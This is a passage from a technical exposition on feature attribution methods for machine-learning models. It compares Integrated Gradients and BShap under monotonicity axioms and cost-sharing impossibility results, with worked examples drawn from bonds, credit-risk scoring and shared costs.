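The axioms on monotonicity and marginal effects compare attributions for different values of one feature in one model. People also compare attributions across models, for example to see which of two investments is more exposed to interest rates, and across features within a model, for example to see whether a very late payment counts for more than a slightly late one. IG gets both comparisons right, per unit of change, if the stronger effect is stronger at every point between the baseline and the input. It can get them wrong if we know the effect is stronger only from comparing the model's outputs at the baseline and the input.

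### Comparing two models

Chen and Gao call the first comparison first-order monotonic dominance. Suppose models f and g share feature i and perhaps some others, while each may also have features of its own. Model f dominates g in feature i if

∂f/∂xᵢ ≥ ∂g/∂xᵢ

whenever the shared features have the same values in both models, whatever the values of the rest. The axiom then requires Aᵢ(f) ≥ Aᵢ(g), provided that the two inputs agree on the shared features, the two baselines do too, and feature i is at or above its baseline. If both models have exactly the same features, this is a special case of symmetric monotonicity.

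Chen and Gao derive the axiom from three others: linearity, average individual monotonicity and a new one called generalised dummy. The dummy axiom requires zero attribution for a feature the model ignores. Generalised dummy also requires that adding or removing such a feature not change any other feature's attribution. A method that used IG for models with an even number of features and BShap for the rest would satisfy dummy but violate generalised dummy. IG satisfies both, because an ignored feature has no effect on the other partial derivatives.

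The proof has three steps:

1. Combine the features of both models into one list, and let each model ignore the features it does not use. By generalised dummy, this leaves the attributions for feature i unchanged.
2. Let h = f − g. Dominance means that ∂h/∂xᵢ is never negative, so h never falls as feature i rises. By average individual monotonicity, Aᵢ(h) ≥ 0.
3. By linearity, Aᵢ(h) = Aᵢ(f) − Aᵢ(g). Therefore Aᵢ(f) ≥ Aᵢ(g).

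BShap satisfies the same three axioms, so it also satisfies dominance. Conversely, if f is monotone in feature i, it dominates any constant g, so dominance requires Aᵢ(f) to be at least zero. Dominance and average individual monotonicity are therefore equivalent for methods that satisfy linearity and generalised dummy.

Consider two hypothetical bonds that each pay $10,000 in ten years. At an interest rate r, the government bond is worth 10,000 × e^(−10r). The company bond is worth 10,000 × e^(−10(r + s)), where s is the extra return that investors demand because the company might default. This spread is a feature that the government bond does not have. A rise in r lowers both prices, and as long as s is positive, it always takes more dollars off the government bond. With a baseline of zero for both features, a rate of 4% and a spread of 2%, the attributions are:

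| Position | Value | IG, rate | IG, spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bond | $6,703 | −$3,297 | none |
| Company bond | $5,488 | −$3,008 | −$1,504 |
| Own the first, owe the second | $1,215 | −$289 | +$1,504 |

The rate's attribution is more negative for the government bond, as the axiom requires. The last row is a hedge, in which the investor buys one bond and sells the other short, hoping that their losses from rising rates cancel out. As Chen and Gao point out, a method that satisfies dominance will show that such a position still carries interest-rate risk, which here is the remaining −$289.

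Dominance has to hold everywhere. A 30-year bond is more sensitive to the interest rate than a ten-year bond with the same payment only while the rate is below about 5.5%. Above that, the 30-year bond loses fewer dollars for each further rise, because so little of its price is left. Neither bond dominates the other, so the axiom doesn't constrain their attributions. At 12%, with a baseline rate of zero, IG attributes −$9,727 to the rate for the 30-year bond and −$6,988 for the ten-year bond. Yet a further rise would cost the holder of the 30-year bond only about $82 per percentage point, compared with $301 for the ten-year bond. The attributions rank the bonds by their losses relative to the baseline, not by their current sensitivity.

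### Comparing two features

Within one model, the question is whether a feature that matters more also gets more attribution. Suppose x₁ counts a borrower's payments that were more than 60 days late and x₂ counts those that were 30 to 59 days late. One more of the longer delays should raise the predicted risk of default at least as much as one more of the shorter delays. With all other features fixed and c positive,

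f(x₁ + c, x₂) ≥ f(x₁, x₂ + c)

Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, distinguish two forms of this property. Strong pairwise monotonicity requires the inequality for all values of x₁ and x₂, while weak pairwise monotonicity requires it only when x₁ = x₂. Maya Gupta and colleagues had earlier called the strong form monotonic dominance, which is easy to confuse with the axiom for two models. For a smooth model, the strong form means that ∂f/∂x₁ ≥ ∂f/∂x₂ everywhere, while the weak form implies this only where x₁ = x₂.

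The strong form applies to late payments, because a longer delay is always more serious. Chen illustrates the weak form with applicants to graduate programmes in science. If a student has equal scores in mathematics and verbal reasoning, an extra point in mathematics should help more than an extra verbal point. But a student who is excellent at mathematics and very weak verbally might gain more from the verbal point.

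A model can fit its training data perfectly and still lack the strong form. In an example from Chen and Ye, no borrower in the data has exactly one late payment of each kind. An additive model fitted to these data predicts a 50% risk of default for such a borrower, but only 40% for a borrower with two of the longer delays. The first borrower could therefore lower their predicted risk by leaving the less overdue payment unpaid for another month.

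Chen and Ye also prove that additive models usually cannot have the strong form when effects diminish. If the slope for x₁ reaches zero anywhere, the slope for x₂, which must never exceed it, has to be zero everywhere. A realistic model of late payments therefore needs interactions, and interactions make IG and BShap disagree.

Chen turns both forms into axioms for attributions. If the model has the property and both features are above their baselines, the axioms require

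A₁ / (x₁ − x'₁) ≥ A₂ / (x₂ − x'₂)

Average strong pairwise monotonicity requires this for every such input, while average weak pairwise monotonicity requires it only for inputs with x₁ = x₂. Dividing by the change makes sense for two counts of payments or two test scores on the same scale. It would mean little for a count of payments and an income in dollars, because changing the currency would change the comparison.

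IG satisfies the strong axiom, because that axiom is symmetric monotonicity applied to two features of one model. For the weak axiom, the derivatives are guaranteed to be in the right order only where x₁ = x₂, so this equality has to hold along the whole line from the baseline to the input. It does if the two features have equal baselines, and Chen proves that both IG and BShap then satisfy the axiom. With unequal baselines, both can fail. Chen's example is 4.5x₁ − x₁² + 4x₂ − x₂², for features between 0 and 2. At (2, 2) with a zero baseline, the attributions are 5 and 4, or 2.5 and 2 per unit. If the baseline for x₁ is 1 instead, its attribution drops to 1.5 for one unit of change, while x₂ still gets 2 per unit. If x₁ is the mathematics score, the new baseline represents a student who is already fairly good at mathematics, and further points in that subject add less to the output.

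BShap can violate the strong axiom even with a zero baseline. Take a model that Chen uses for late payments:

f(x₁, x₂) = min(0.2x₁ + 0.1x₂, 0.3)

Each longer delay adds 0.2 to the risk and each shorter delay adds 0.1, until the total reaches a cap of 0.3. For a borrower with ten longer delays and one shorter delay, the attributions are:

| Method | Ten longer delays | One shorter delay | Per longer delay | Per shorter delay |
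|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.286 | 0.014 | 0.0286 | 0.0143 |
| BShap | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.0250 | 0.0500 |

BShap reverses the order, making a shorter delay look twice as serious as a longer one, because it switches all ten longer delays at once. Together they would add 2.0 without the cap, but with it they add at most 0.3. The single shorter delay adds its full 0.1 whenever it is switched first. On IG's line, both counts grow together, and the output reaches the cap one seventh of the way along. Both features stop contributing at that point, so IG preserves the 2 to 1 ratio between a longer delay and a shorter one.

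A counterexample does not need the cap. Chen's own uses the smooth function log(1 + 10x₁ + 9x₂) at (4, 1), where the per-unit effects of x₁ and x₂ are always in the ratio 10 to 9. IG preserves this ratio, giving about 0.80 and 0.72 per unit, while BShap reverses the order, giving about 0.67 and 1.25.

A lender who looked only at totals would miss the reversal, because BShap still gives the ten longer delays more in total than the single shorter one. Totals can also rank the shorter delays first without any error. In the capped model, when a borrower has one longer delay and ten shorter ones, IG attributes 0.05 to the longer delay and 0.25 to the shorter ones because there are ten of them.

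Chen also tested the strong axiom on two networks trained on a public credit dataset. One had been trained to respect the strong form. For a borrower with two payments at least 90 days late and one 60 to 89 days late, BShap still gave the longer delays less attribution per payment, while IG kept the right order. On the other network, which had no such constraint, both methods gave one borrower's 90-day delays less attribution per payment than the 60-day ones. IG is more useful for checking whether a network has the strong form. Because IG satisfies the axiom, its reversal proves that the second network lacks that form, whereas BShap's reversal could have come from the method itself.

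IG's guarantee applies to two features of the same input, so it doesn't cover what happens when a late payment becomes later still. Chen and colleagues give an example with the model σ(−10 + 5x₁ + 10x₂ − 10x₃), where x₁ counts shorter delays and x₂ counts longer ones. When a borrower's three shorter delays all become longer ones, the input changes from (3, 3, 2) to (0, 6, 2). The risk rises very slightly, but the total IG attribution for late payments falls from 1.80 to 1.50. BShap's total also falls, from 1.25 to 1.00. Changing the input changes the line from the baseline along which IG integrates, and the pairwise axioms don't restrict how attributions differ between two lines.

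### Comparing outputs at only two values

All of these results for IG rest on conditions about derivatives. Chen and Guo's 2026 definitions, written for text, use only the feature's baseline value and its input value. The axioms keep their names but cover different cases:

| Axiom | Condition on derivatives | Condition on the two endpoint values |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual monotonicity | The output never falls as the feature rises | Switching the feature from baseline to input value never lowers the output |
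| First-order monotonic dominance | The slope for the feature is always at least as large in f as in g | Switching the feature always changes f by at least as much as g |
| Pairwise monotonicity | The slope for one feature is at least as large as for the other | Switching only the first feature gives at least as high an output as switching only the second |

In each case, the condition must hold for all values of the remaining features. The pairwise axiom also has a different conclusion, because Chen and Guo compare total attributions instead of attributions per unit.

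If a model's output never falls as a feature rises, it is no lower at the end than at the start, but an output that ends no lower may still have fallen along the way. The endpoint versions of the first two axioms therefore apply to more models, which makes them harder for an attribution method to satisfy.

BShap satisfies all three endpoint axioms. It uses only outputs in which each feature has one of its two values, so the conditions apply directly to the numbers in its formula. One of Chen and Guo's examples shows this with a language model that estimates the probability that the sentence "The company is a leading AI lending marketplace" describes a technology company or a finance company. The baseline sentence has neither "AI" nor "lending".

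| Words included | Technology | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| "AI" | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| "lending" | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.33 |

The technology and finance probabilities can be treated as the outputs of two models. Adding "AI" raises the technology probability by 0.58 when "lending" is absent and by 0.51 when it is present, and lowers the finance probability in both cases. BShap must therefore give "AI" a higher attribution for technology (0.55) than for finance (−0.31).

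The corresponding property in game theory is strong monotonicity, which requires that a player who adds at least as much to every group in one game as in another gets at least as large a payoff in the first game. In *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, Basteck and Huettner (2023) recall H. Peyton Young's 1985 result that this property is characteristic of the Shapley value, and add that researchers often cite it as a reason for using the Shapley value.

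IG can fail the endpoint axioms, and it fails the pairwise one on the capped model. For a borrower with two longer delays and ten shorter ones, either group alone would reach the cap of 0.3, so the endpoint condition holds in both directions and the two groups must get equal attributions. BShap gives each group 0.15, but IG gives the longer delays 0.086 and the shorter ones 0.214. On this model, BShap fails the 2023 pairwise axiom and satisfies the 2026 one, while IG does the opposite.

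Chen and Guo do not give a worked example of IG breaking their axioms. A function invented for the purpose shows how the other two can fail:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁(1 − x₁)x₂

The baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). Switching x₁ from 0 to 1 never changes the output, which is 0 at both values whatever x₂ is. The endpoint version of average individual monotonicity therefore requires an attribution of at least zero for x₁. On the line from baseline to input, both features equal t, so

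IG₁ = ∫₀¹ (1 − 2t) × t dt = 1/2 − 2/3 = −1/6

IG₂ = ∫₀¹ t(1 − t) dt = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6

The attribution for x₁ is negative, so IG fails the axiom. IG also fails endpoint dominance. Let g be a model whose output is always 0. Switching x₁ changes neither f nor g, so under endpoint dominance x₁ should get at least as much attribution in f as in g. IG gives it −1/6 in f and 0 in g.

This is consistent with the earlier proofs. The output rises with x₁ up to 1/2 and then falls, so the model is not monotone in x₁ and the derivative axioms do not apply. The attribution to x₁ is negative because x₂ is larger on the second half of the line, which magnifies the fall. BShap uses only the values 0 and 1 for x₁, and gives both features zero.

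Which answer is better depends on whether the values between the baseline and the input are meaningful. If x₁ is an amount of fertiliser and x₂ is sunlight, the model describes a crop that yields nothing with no fertiliser or with far too much. A moderate amount is possible, and IG's attributions reflect how the yield would rise and fall between those endpoints, which an endpoint comparison would miss.

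If x₁ records whether a borrower owns a home, it can only be 0 or 1. The invented function and the model that always outputs 0 then agree on every possible borrower, yet IG explains them differently. Implementation invariance does not rule this out, because the two functions differ at values such as 1/2. But the training data contain only zeros and ones for such a feature, so they do not determine the network's output in between. The same is true of categories encoded as several on-off features, and of points between two word embeddings. Chen raises a milder version of the problem for counts. IG can be applied to the number of defaults, but it uses the network's output at fractional numbers of defaults.

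Chen and Ye also prove that strong and weak pairwise monotonicity are equivalent for on-off features. Both features must be at 0 before we can compare the effects of adding each one, so they always start equal. If both have a baseline of 0 and an input value of 1, attributions per unit equal total attributions, and BShap's reversal in the capped model cannot occur. IG still satisfies the derivative axioms for such features, but developers would have to check the network's slopes at fractional values to know whether those axioms apply.

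Sarpong and Commey say that anyone reporting attributions should state the path and the rule for representing an absent feature, among other choices. The path can matter even for a model as simple as x₁x₂, where raising x₁ before x₂ gives x₂ all the credit. But for on-off features, IG can fail the endpoint versions of average individual monotonicity and dominance only if the output is nonlinear in some feature between its two values. If the output is linear in each feature when the others are fixed, the slope for a feature equals the change in output divided by the change in that feature, so the endpoint and derivative conditions are the same and IG satisfies both versions.

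## Can any method satisfy all of these axioms?

IG satisfies proportionality and violates demand monotonicity, while BShap does the reverse. No additive method that satisfies Dummy can satisfy both axioms. Friedman and Moulin proved this for cost sharing in the 1990s, and the result carries over to models.

### The theorem

Additivity is the cost-sharing counterpart of linearity: each user's share of the sum of two costs is the sum of their shares of each. Under Dummy, users who never affect the cost pay nothing. The shares must also add up to the cost, and nobody's share can be negative. Friedman and Moulin then consider four further axioms:

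- **Scale invariance:** the units in which each good is measured do not affect the shares.
- **Demand monotonicity:** a user who demands more never pays less.
- **Average-cost pricing:** if the goods are interchangeable, so that only the total quantity affects the cost, every unit has the same price. This is proportionality under its older name.
- **Upper bound:** if the goods are interchangeable, there is a cap on each share. A natural cap is what the total cost would be if every user demanded the same amount as this one, which protects small users from costs that only large users cause.

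Only three of the six possible pairs are compatible, and each leaves a single method or family of methods:

| Axioms | Methods that satisfy both |
|---|---|
| Scale invariance, demand monotonicity | Random-order methods |
| Scale invariance, average-cost pricing | Aumann-Shapley (IG) |
| Demand monotonicity, upper bound | Serial cost sharing |
| Demand monotonicity, average-cost pricing | None |
| Scale invariance, upper bound | None |
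| Average-cost pricing, upper bound | None |

Like BShap, random-order methods supply each user's whole demand at once, but they may weight some orders more than others. Adding the symmetry axiom leaves only the Shapley-Shubik method, which is the same as BShap.

### A phone bill that no method can divide

A small example shows why demand monotonicity conflicts with average-cost pricing. Two people share a phone plan whose first gigabyte is free and whose further gigabytes cost $1 each. Let f be the amount that the second person's use adds to the bill:

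f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) − max(0, x₁ − 1)

This amount never falls when either person uses more. The first person affects it by using up the free gigabyte.

The axioms leave no choice about the first person's share of f. The whole bill, max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), depends only on total use, so average-cost pricing gives the first person the fraction x₁/(x₁ + x₂) of it. The other term, max(0, x₁ − 1), does not involve the second person, so by Dummy the first person pays all of it. By additivity, the first person's share of f is the difference. If the second person always uses one gigabyte, the amounts are:

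| x₁ | Whole bill | First person's share of it | First person's bill alone | First person's share of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $0.50 | $0 | $0.50 |
| 3 | $3 | $2.25 | $2 | $0.25 |
| 9 | $9 | $8.10 | $8 | $0.10 |

In every row f is $1, yet the first person's share falls as their use rises. The calculation doesn't use gradients or paths, so it applies to every attribution method that satisfies completeness, linearity, Dummy and proportionality. The result doesn't depend on the creases in the bill either, because a smooth convex curve close to the bill gives nearly the same numbers.

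BShap gives the first person $0.50 of f in every row. It can do so because it does not charge average cost for the whole bill. When x₁ is 3, it gives the first person $2.50 of the $3, while average cost would give $2.25.

### Why each compatible pair leaves so little

The other results are easier to understand if one imagines supplying the demands one unit at a time and charging each increase in cost to whoever receives the unit. In *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods*, Moulin and Vohra (2003) show that when demands come in whole units, every additive method that satisfies Dummy is an average over such sequences, and that the choice of sequences cannot depend on the cost function. For demands of 2 and 3, there are ten possible sequences, and BShap uses two of them. The original uniqueness claim for IG relied on Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem, which extends Moulin and Vohra's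 result to continuous demands.

In this picture, demand monotonicity means that a unit's arrival point can't change when its user's demand grows. Suppose user A receives their first unit when user B has received half of B's demand. If A's demand grows, that unit must still arrive at the same point. Otherwise, A would no longer be billed for a cost that arises only at that point.

Scale invariance also requires that only percentages of each demand matter. A user's first unit is 100% of a demand for one unit and 10% of a demand for ten. Since that unit has to stay in place, the method must supply the first 10% and the last 10% of a demand at the same point in the other users' progress. It therefore has to supply each demand all at once, which leaves only the random-order methods.

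Average-cost pricing combined with scale invariance leads to Aumann-Shapley pricing because it also fixes the shares of costs such as (2x₁ + x₂)³. Measuring the first good in units half as large turns this into a cost that depends only on the total. Additivity then determines the shares of other costs, for example through the identity

x₁²x₂ = [ (2x₁ + x₂)³ − 2(x₁ + x₂)³ − 6x₁³ + x₂³ ] / 6

At (1, 1), average-cost pricing charges the first user 18 of the 27 in the first term, 8 of the 16 in the second, all 6 in the third, and nothing in the fourth. The result is (18 − 8 − 6)/6 = 2/3, the same as IG. Similar identities cover all polynomials, and approximation extends the result to other cost functions.

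Average-cost pricing violates the upper bound. Suppose two users demand ten units and one unit of the same good, the first two units are free, and each further unit costs $1. The total bill is $9, and average-cost pricing charges the small user $0.82 of it. The upper bound on that user's charge is zero, because there would be no bill if both users demanded one unit.

To respect this cap, a method must supply the small user's unit before the total supplied passes two, when the large user has received at most 10% of their demand. If the users swap demands, the method must finish supplying the other user by the same point. Scale invariance requires the method to supply the same percentages of each user's demand in both cases, so it must violate one of the two caps.

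### Serial cost sharing

Demand monotonicity and the upper bound are compatible. With two users, the upper bound requires a user who demands h units to receive them all before the total reaches 2h. Demand monotonicity keeps those units in place when the user's demand grows. Neither user can get ahead of the other, so they receive equal amounts until the smaller demand is met.

Moulin and Shenker's *Serial Cost Sharing* (1992) had proposed this rule for users of a single good. The user with the smallest demand pays an equal share of what it would cost if everyone demanded that amount. The user with the next smallest demand pays the same amount, plus a share of the added cost of raising every demand but the smallest to the second-smallest level. All users except the first split this added cost equally, and the rule continues the same way up to the largest demand.

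When the cost is the cube of total demand and the users demand 5 and 1, serial cost sharing charges the small user half of 2³, or 4. The large user pays the other 4 and the remaining 208, for a total of 212. IG charges the small user 36 and BShap charges 46, both far above the cap of 8.

Friedman and Moulin's version also covers goods of different kinds. All demands grow at the same rate, and each stops when it is met. For the painting function x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂) at (9, 1), the path runs diagonally to (1, 1) and then horizontally to (9, 1). This method attributes 0.65 to x₁ and 0.25 to x₂, whereas IG attributes 0.09 to x₁ and 0.81 to x₂.

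The drawback of serial cost sharing is that its attributions depend on the features' units, because it increases all features at the same rate. For the product x₁x₂ at (2, 3), the serial attributions are 2 and 4. If the dataset records x₁ in units half as large, they become 3.75 and 2.25, so the ranking reverses. A credit model that combines missed payments with income in dollars has no natural common unit. Image pixels share a scale, but serial cost sharing would still violate proportionality for them.

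### From cost shares to attributions

The impossibility result also applies to attribution methods, because every cost-sharing problem is an attribution problem with a zero baseline and an increasing model. A method that satisfied all the axioms for every model would therefore satisfy them for every cost-sharing problem, which the result rules out.

Sundararajan and Najmi carried over the positive results too, using their conversion of attribution problems into cost-sharing problems. Their two characterisations differ in one axiom:

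| Method | Shared axioms | Distinguishing axiom |
|---|---|---|
| BShap | Linearity, Dummy, affine scale invariance, symmetry | Demand monotonicity |
| IG | Linearity, Dummy, affine scale invariance, symmetry | Proportionality |

Both results also need completeness, which Sundararajan and Najmi regard as part of the definition of the problem. Without it, a method that assigned zero to every feature would satisfy both lists. Both results also need non-decreasing positivity, the axiom missing from the 2017 list. With those additions, anyone who accepts the shared axioms and wants demand monotonicity has to use BShap.

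### What BShap guarantees and what it costs

BShap satisfies demand monotonicity because a feature's attribution is an average of output differences, and raising the feature in a monotone model cannot lower any of them. This argument does not require gradients, so it covers tree ensembles, and it holds for any baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi note that averaging BShap over several baselines also preserves the property. Because the argument applies to each feature order separately, it still holds when software samples orders to save time, provided that it uses the same sample before and after the feature is raised. With a new sample each time, random error can make the attribution appear to fall.

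BShap often has to be estimated by sampling, because an exact calculation with 20 features needs the model's output at 1,048,576 combinations. A single feature order needs 21 outputs, so 100 sampled orders need at most 2,100. The number of gradients IG needs does not depend directly on the number of features. BShap does not satisfy proportionality, which is why it attributed more per thousand dollars to a small loan than to a large one when the model used only their sum.

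A more serious cost in some applications is that BShap needs the model's output for inputs that mix values from the baseline and the explained input. Chen and Gao illustrate this with options on the S&P 500 stock index in 2008. On August 1 the index stood at about 1270 and its volatility, as measured by the VIX index, was about 0.23. By November 21 the index had fallen to 756 and volatility had reached 0.81. To divide the change in an option's price between the two, BShap needs the model's output at four points:

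| Index | Volatility | Observed? |
|---|---|---|
| 1270 | 0.23 | Yes, on August 1 |
| 756 | 0.81 | Yes, on November 21 |
| 1270 | 0.81 | No |
| 756 | 0.23 | No |

Volatility tends to rise when share prices fall, so the training data contain nothing like the last two combinations. Each difference in the BShap formula uses one of them. If the network overestimates the price at (1270, 0.81) by $10, BShap shifts $5 of attribution from the index to volatility. The total remains correct, so checking completeness would not reveal the error.

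Chen and Gao turn this concern into an axiom called convex geometry. It applies when the region covered by the training data is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If the baseline and the explained input both lie in such a region, the method may evaluate the model only there. IG satisfies the axiom because it follows the straight line from the baseline to the input. Halfway along the line between the two dates, it uses an index of 1013 and a volatility of 0.52. Chen and Gao consider the path reasonable because some of the data lie near it.

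The guarantee no longer applies when the region is not convex. If the index and volatility move along a curve, a straight line between two points on the curve may pass through combinations of values that don't occur in the data.

Path methods that choose their path from the input and baseline alone also cannot both satisfy demand monotonicity and stay inside every convex training region. The region could be a very thin strip around the line from the baseline to the input. Only IG's path fits inside every such strip, and IG violates demand monotonicity. Serial cost sharing leaves the observed data in the 2008 example. Its path changes both features at equal rates, and the index fell by 514 points while volatility rose by 0.58, so volatility would finish rising before the index had fallen by even one point. The path would pass almost exactly through the unobserved combination of a normal index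 and crisis volatility.

### Raising several features at once

Demand monotonicity concerns one feature at a time. *On Demand Responsiveness in Additive Cost Sharing* (Moulin and Sprumont, 2004) proposes a stronger requirement, group monotonicity, which says that if several users raise their demands, they must not all pay less. The paper reports that neither Aumann-Shapley nor Shapley-Shubik satisfies it, so IG and BShap both fail. IG can fail even when only one feature increases. BShap can fail only when there are at least three features, because with two, the attributions sum to an output that has not fallen, so they cannot both decrease.

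Consider a hypothetical model of default risk:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = min(x₁ + x₂, 2) × x₃

Here x₁ counts late card payments, x₂ counts late loan payments, and x₃ is 1 for applicants without savings and 0 for everyone else. The baseline is zero. An applicant without savings goes from one late payment of each kind to two of each, while the output stays at 2:

| Method | x₁ and x₂, before | x₁ and x₂, after | x₃, before | x₃, after |
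|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.50 each | 0.25 each | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| BShap | 0.50 each | 0.33 each | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Serial | 0.50 each | 0.50 each | 1.00 | 1.00 |

BShap correctly increases the attribution of the feature raised at each separate step. Raising x₁ alone increases its attribution from 0.50 to 0.67 but lowers x₂'s to 0.17. Then raising x₂ increases its attribution to 0.33 but lowers x₁'s to 0.33. Each feature's attribution falls more when the other feature is raised than it increases when the feature itself is raised.

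Moulin and Sprumont name serial cost sharing as the main example of a group-monotonic method. Sprumont (2010), in *An Axiomatization of the Serial Cost-Sharing Method*, later characterised the method using group monotonicity as the central axiom. A developer who chooses serial cost sharing for its group guarantee has to accept attributions that depend on units.

### Giving up Dummy or additivity

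The theorem does not rule out methods that violate Dummy or additivity. A method that violates Dummy could divide the output among the features in proportion to their values. This method is additive, charges average cost and satisfies demand monotonicity when all values are positive. Moulin and Vohra point out that such rules are common in practice, as when the post charges the same for rural and urban letters although their delivery costs differ. But proportional division would be useless for explaining a model, because it would credit features that the model ignores.

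Without additivity, the axioms are compatible for cost sharing. The simplest method that shows this divides the cost in proportion to each user's term in the sum when the cost depends only on a weighted sum of the demands with nonnegative weights, and uses BShap otherwise. It satisfies Dummy, scale invariance, average-cost pricing and demand monotonicity. But nobody would want to use it, because adding a tiny interaction to (x₁ + x₂)³ would switch the method from the first formula to the second, and the attributions at (5, 1) would jump from IG's values to roughly BShap's.

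Economists have found more natural methods that the theorem does not cover. *Ordinal proportional cost sharing* (Wang and Zhu, 2002) extends a method that Sprumont had proposed for two users to any number of users. The method combines average-cost pricing with ordinality, which requires the shares to stay the same under any change of measuring scale, including a nonlinear one such as squaring. Ordinality implies scale invariance, and the only additive method that satisfies Dummy, average-cost pricing and scale invariance is Aumann-Shapley. Aumann-Shapley is not ordinal, so the extended method must violate additivity or Dummy.

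Attribution methods whose path depends on the model, such as guided integrated gradients, also generally violate additivity. If a lender's score is the average of two networks' outputs, the path for the score may differ from the path for either network, so the score's attributions may not equal the average of the networks' attributions. These methods fall outside the theorem's scope, but that alone doesn't guarantee demand monotonicity. Guided integrated gradients adapts its path to reduce noise, which doesn't ensure that the new path covers the old one when a feature's value increases.

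For models, the axioms also conflict in a way that no choice of path can remove, because a feature can lie below its baseline, whereas a user cannot demand a negative amount. In the earlier logistic example, IG's attribution for missed payments fell from 0.987 to 0.750 as the probability of default rose. If the lender records savings as a negative number, that model becomes σ(x₁ + x₂), which depends only on the sum of its features. Every method that satisfies completeness and proportionality, additive or not, must therefore give these same two attributions. Demand monotonicity is compatible with those axioms only if proportionality is restricted to inputs whose features all lie on the same side of the baseline.

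## Is it a fault when an attribution falls while the effect grows?

No additive method that satisfies Dummy can satisfy both demand monotonicity and proportionality, so anyone choosing a method has to decide how much demand monotonicity matters. Researchers disagree about this, and Chen has argued on both sides.

### The case that it is a fault

Most people take a larger attribution to mean a stronger effect. Suppose a borrower misses another payment, the predicted risk of default rises, and the risk attributed to missed payments falls. A borrower who compares the explanations from before and after may conclude that missed payments now matter less, or even that missing the last one helped. Chen and Gao recommend BShap over IG for any application in which it is crucial that attributions grow with the effect.

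Chen and colleagues base their objection on what regulators expect. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, asks for "conceptual soundness" in its handbook on model risk, meaning that models should reflect sound theory and business practice. Chen and colleagues think explanations should meet the same standard. A falling attribution also makes models harder to check, because it could mean that the model's output dips somewhere or only that the line along which IG integrates has moved.

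Another reason cost accountants want demand monotonicity is that people respond to what they are charged. If the painting function x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂) were a shared cost, a user whose partner demands one unit could cut their charge from 0.25 to 0.09 by ordering nine units instead of one. But incentives can also be a reason to use IG. In *Producer Incentives in Cost Allocation*, Young (1985) required a product's unit cost to fall if its marginal cost falls everywhere, so that product managers benefit from becoming more efficient. Young proved that the only "symmetric" method with this property is Aumann-Shapley pricing, the cost-sharing version of IG.

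Neither argument about incentives applies directly to explanations, because attributions don't affect what anyone pays or earns unless a company uses them to set charges or bonuses. For most uses of IG, the case for demand monotonicity therefore depends on whether readers will misunderstand the attributions.

### The case that credit should move

The opposing argument is that an attribution is a share of the whole change from the baseline, not the effect of the latest step. If another feature becomes the bottleneck, that feature should get more credit, and the shares must still add up to the whole change. In the mortgage example, IG gives the house limit all the credit once the house limit is the smaller of the two.

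Sundararajan and Najmi find this reasonable if one sees the smaller value as the critical variable, but they do not think it is clearly better than BShap's answer. They interpret BShap's attributions as the larger value pushing the minimum up and the smaller one pushing it down. That interpretation relies on the misprinted attributions of 2.5 and −1.5. The correct attributions are 0.5 each, which suggests a simpler interpretation, that the two limits share the credit equally because neither produces a loan without the other.

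The bottleneck argument has weaknesses even in the mortgage example. When the income limit is $110,000 and the house limit is $100,000, IG attributes nothing to income because income is not the bottleneck. But the borrower could not have had the loan without income, and if the income limit fell to $50,000, the loan would be halved.

The argument also does not explain the bond example, in which doubling the interest rate from 6% to 12% shrinks the loss attributed to the rate. The payment's attribution falls too, so the payment has not become a new bottleneck.

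### Chen's capped score

Chen argues that demand monotonicity "may not be necessary in some cases", using the capped model of late payments, min(0.2x₁ + 0.1x₂, 0.3), where x₁ counts longer delays and x₂ counts shorter ones. The argument compares several borrowers:

1. A borrower with one delay of each kind has a risk of exactly 0.3, and the attributions should be 0.2 and 0.1.
2. With three longer delays and one shorter one, the risk is still 0.3. Demand monotonicity requires the longer delays to receive at least 0.2, which Chen accepts.
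3. A borrower with four shorter delays and no longer ones also has a risk of 0.3. At the cap, a longer delay costs no more than a shorter one, so Chen concludes that one delay of either kind should count equally.
4. A borrower with two delays of each kind should therefore have attributions of 0.15 and 0.15. The number of longer delays has risen from one to two, but their attribution has fallen from 0.2 to 0.15.

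The equal split in the last step is based on intuition. IG and BShap both give 0.2 and 0.1 at (2, 2) instead. On IG's line, the output reaches the cap halfway along, and until then the longer delays contribute twice as much as the shorter ones. In BShap, the longer delays add 0.3 if they switch first and 0.1 if they switch second, for an average of 0.2.

Even if we accept the equal split, the fall in attribution does not violate demand monotonicity. The axiom applies only when one feature increases, and going from (1, 1) to (2, 2) increases both. The attribution for longer delays may have fallen because of the additional shorter delay, which the axiom allows. IG satisfies demand monotonicity on this model. Above the cap, it gives the longer delays 0.3 × 2x₁/(2x₁ + x₂), which grows with x₁.

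However, the capped model shows a problem with using attributions to judge the effect of a change. Suppose a borrower with three shorter delays and one longer one has a second longer delay. The risk stays at 0.3, but IG's attribution for longer delays rises from 0.12 to about 0.17, and BShap's from 0.10 to 0.15. Both methods satisfy demand monotonicity here, but a reader who took the larger attribution to mean a larger risk would be wrong.

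### Three questions a reader may ask

Chen also makes a stronger point that does not depend on the capped score. Demand monotonicity concerns an increase from the current input, so it implicitly uses that input as a second baseline, whereas the attribution measures a change from the original baseline. Readers may have either comparison in mind, or may want to know how one affects the other.

In the painting example, suppose the first person needs three hours alone and the second needs one. Together they take 45 minutes, compared with a baseline of zero. The first person then slows down and would need four hours alone.

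| Question | How to answer it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the 45 minutes is due to the first person's time? | IG at the original input | 11.25 minutes, or 25% |
| What happens to the total if the first person slows down? | Run the model again | It rises by 3 minutes |
| How does the first person's share change? | IG at both inputs | It falls by 1.65 minutes |

IG is designed to answer the first question, and its answer depends on the baseline and the straight path. BShap's answer is 22.5 minutes. Neither method answers the second question. Running IG twice answers the third, but the result describes the change in the division, not in the output.

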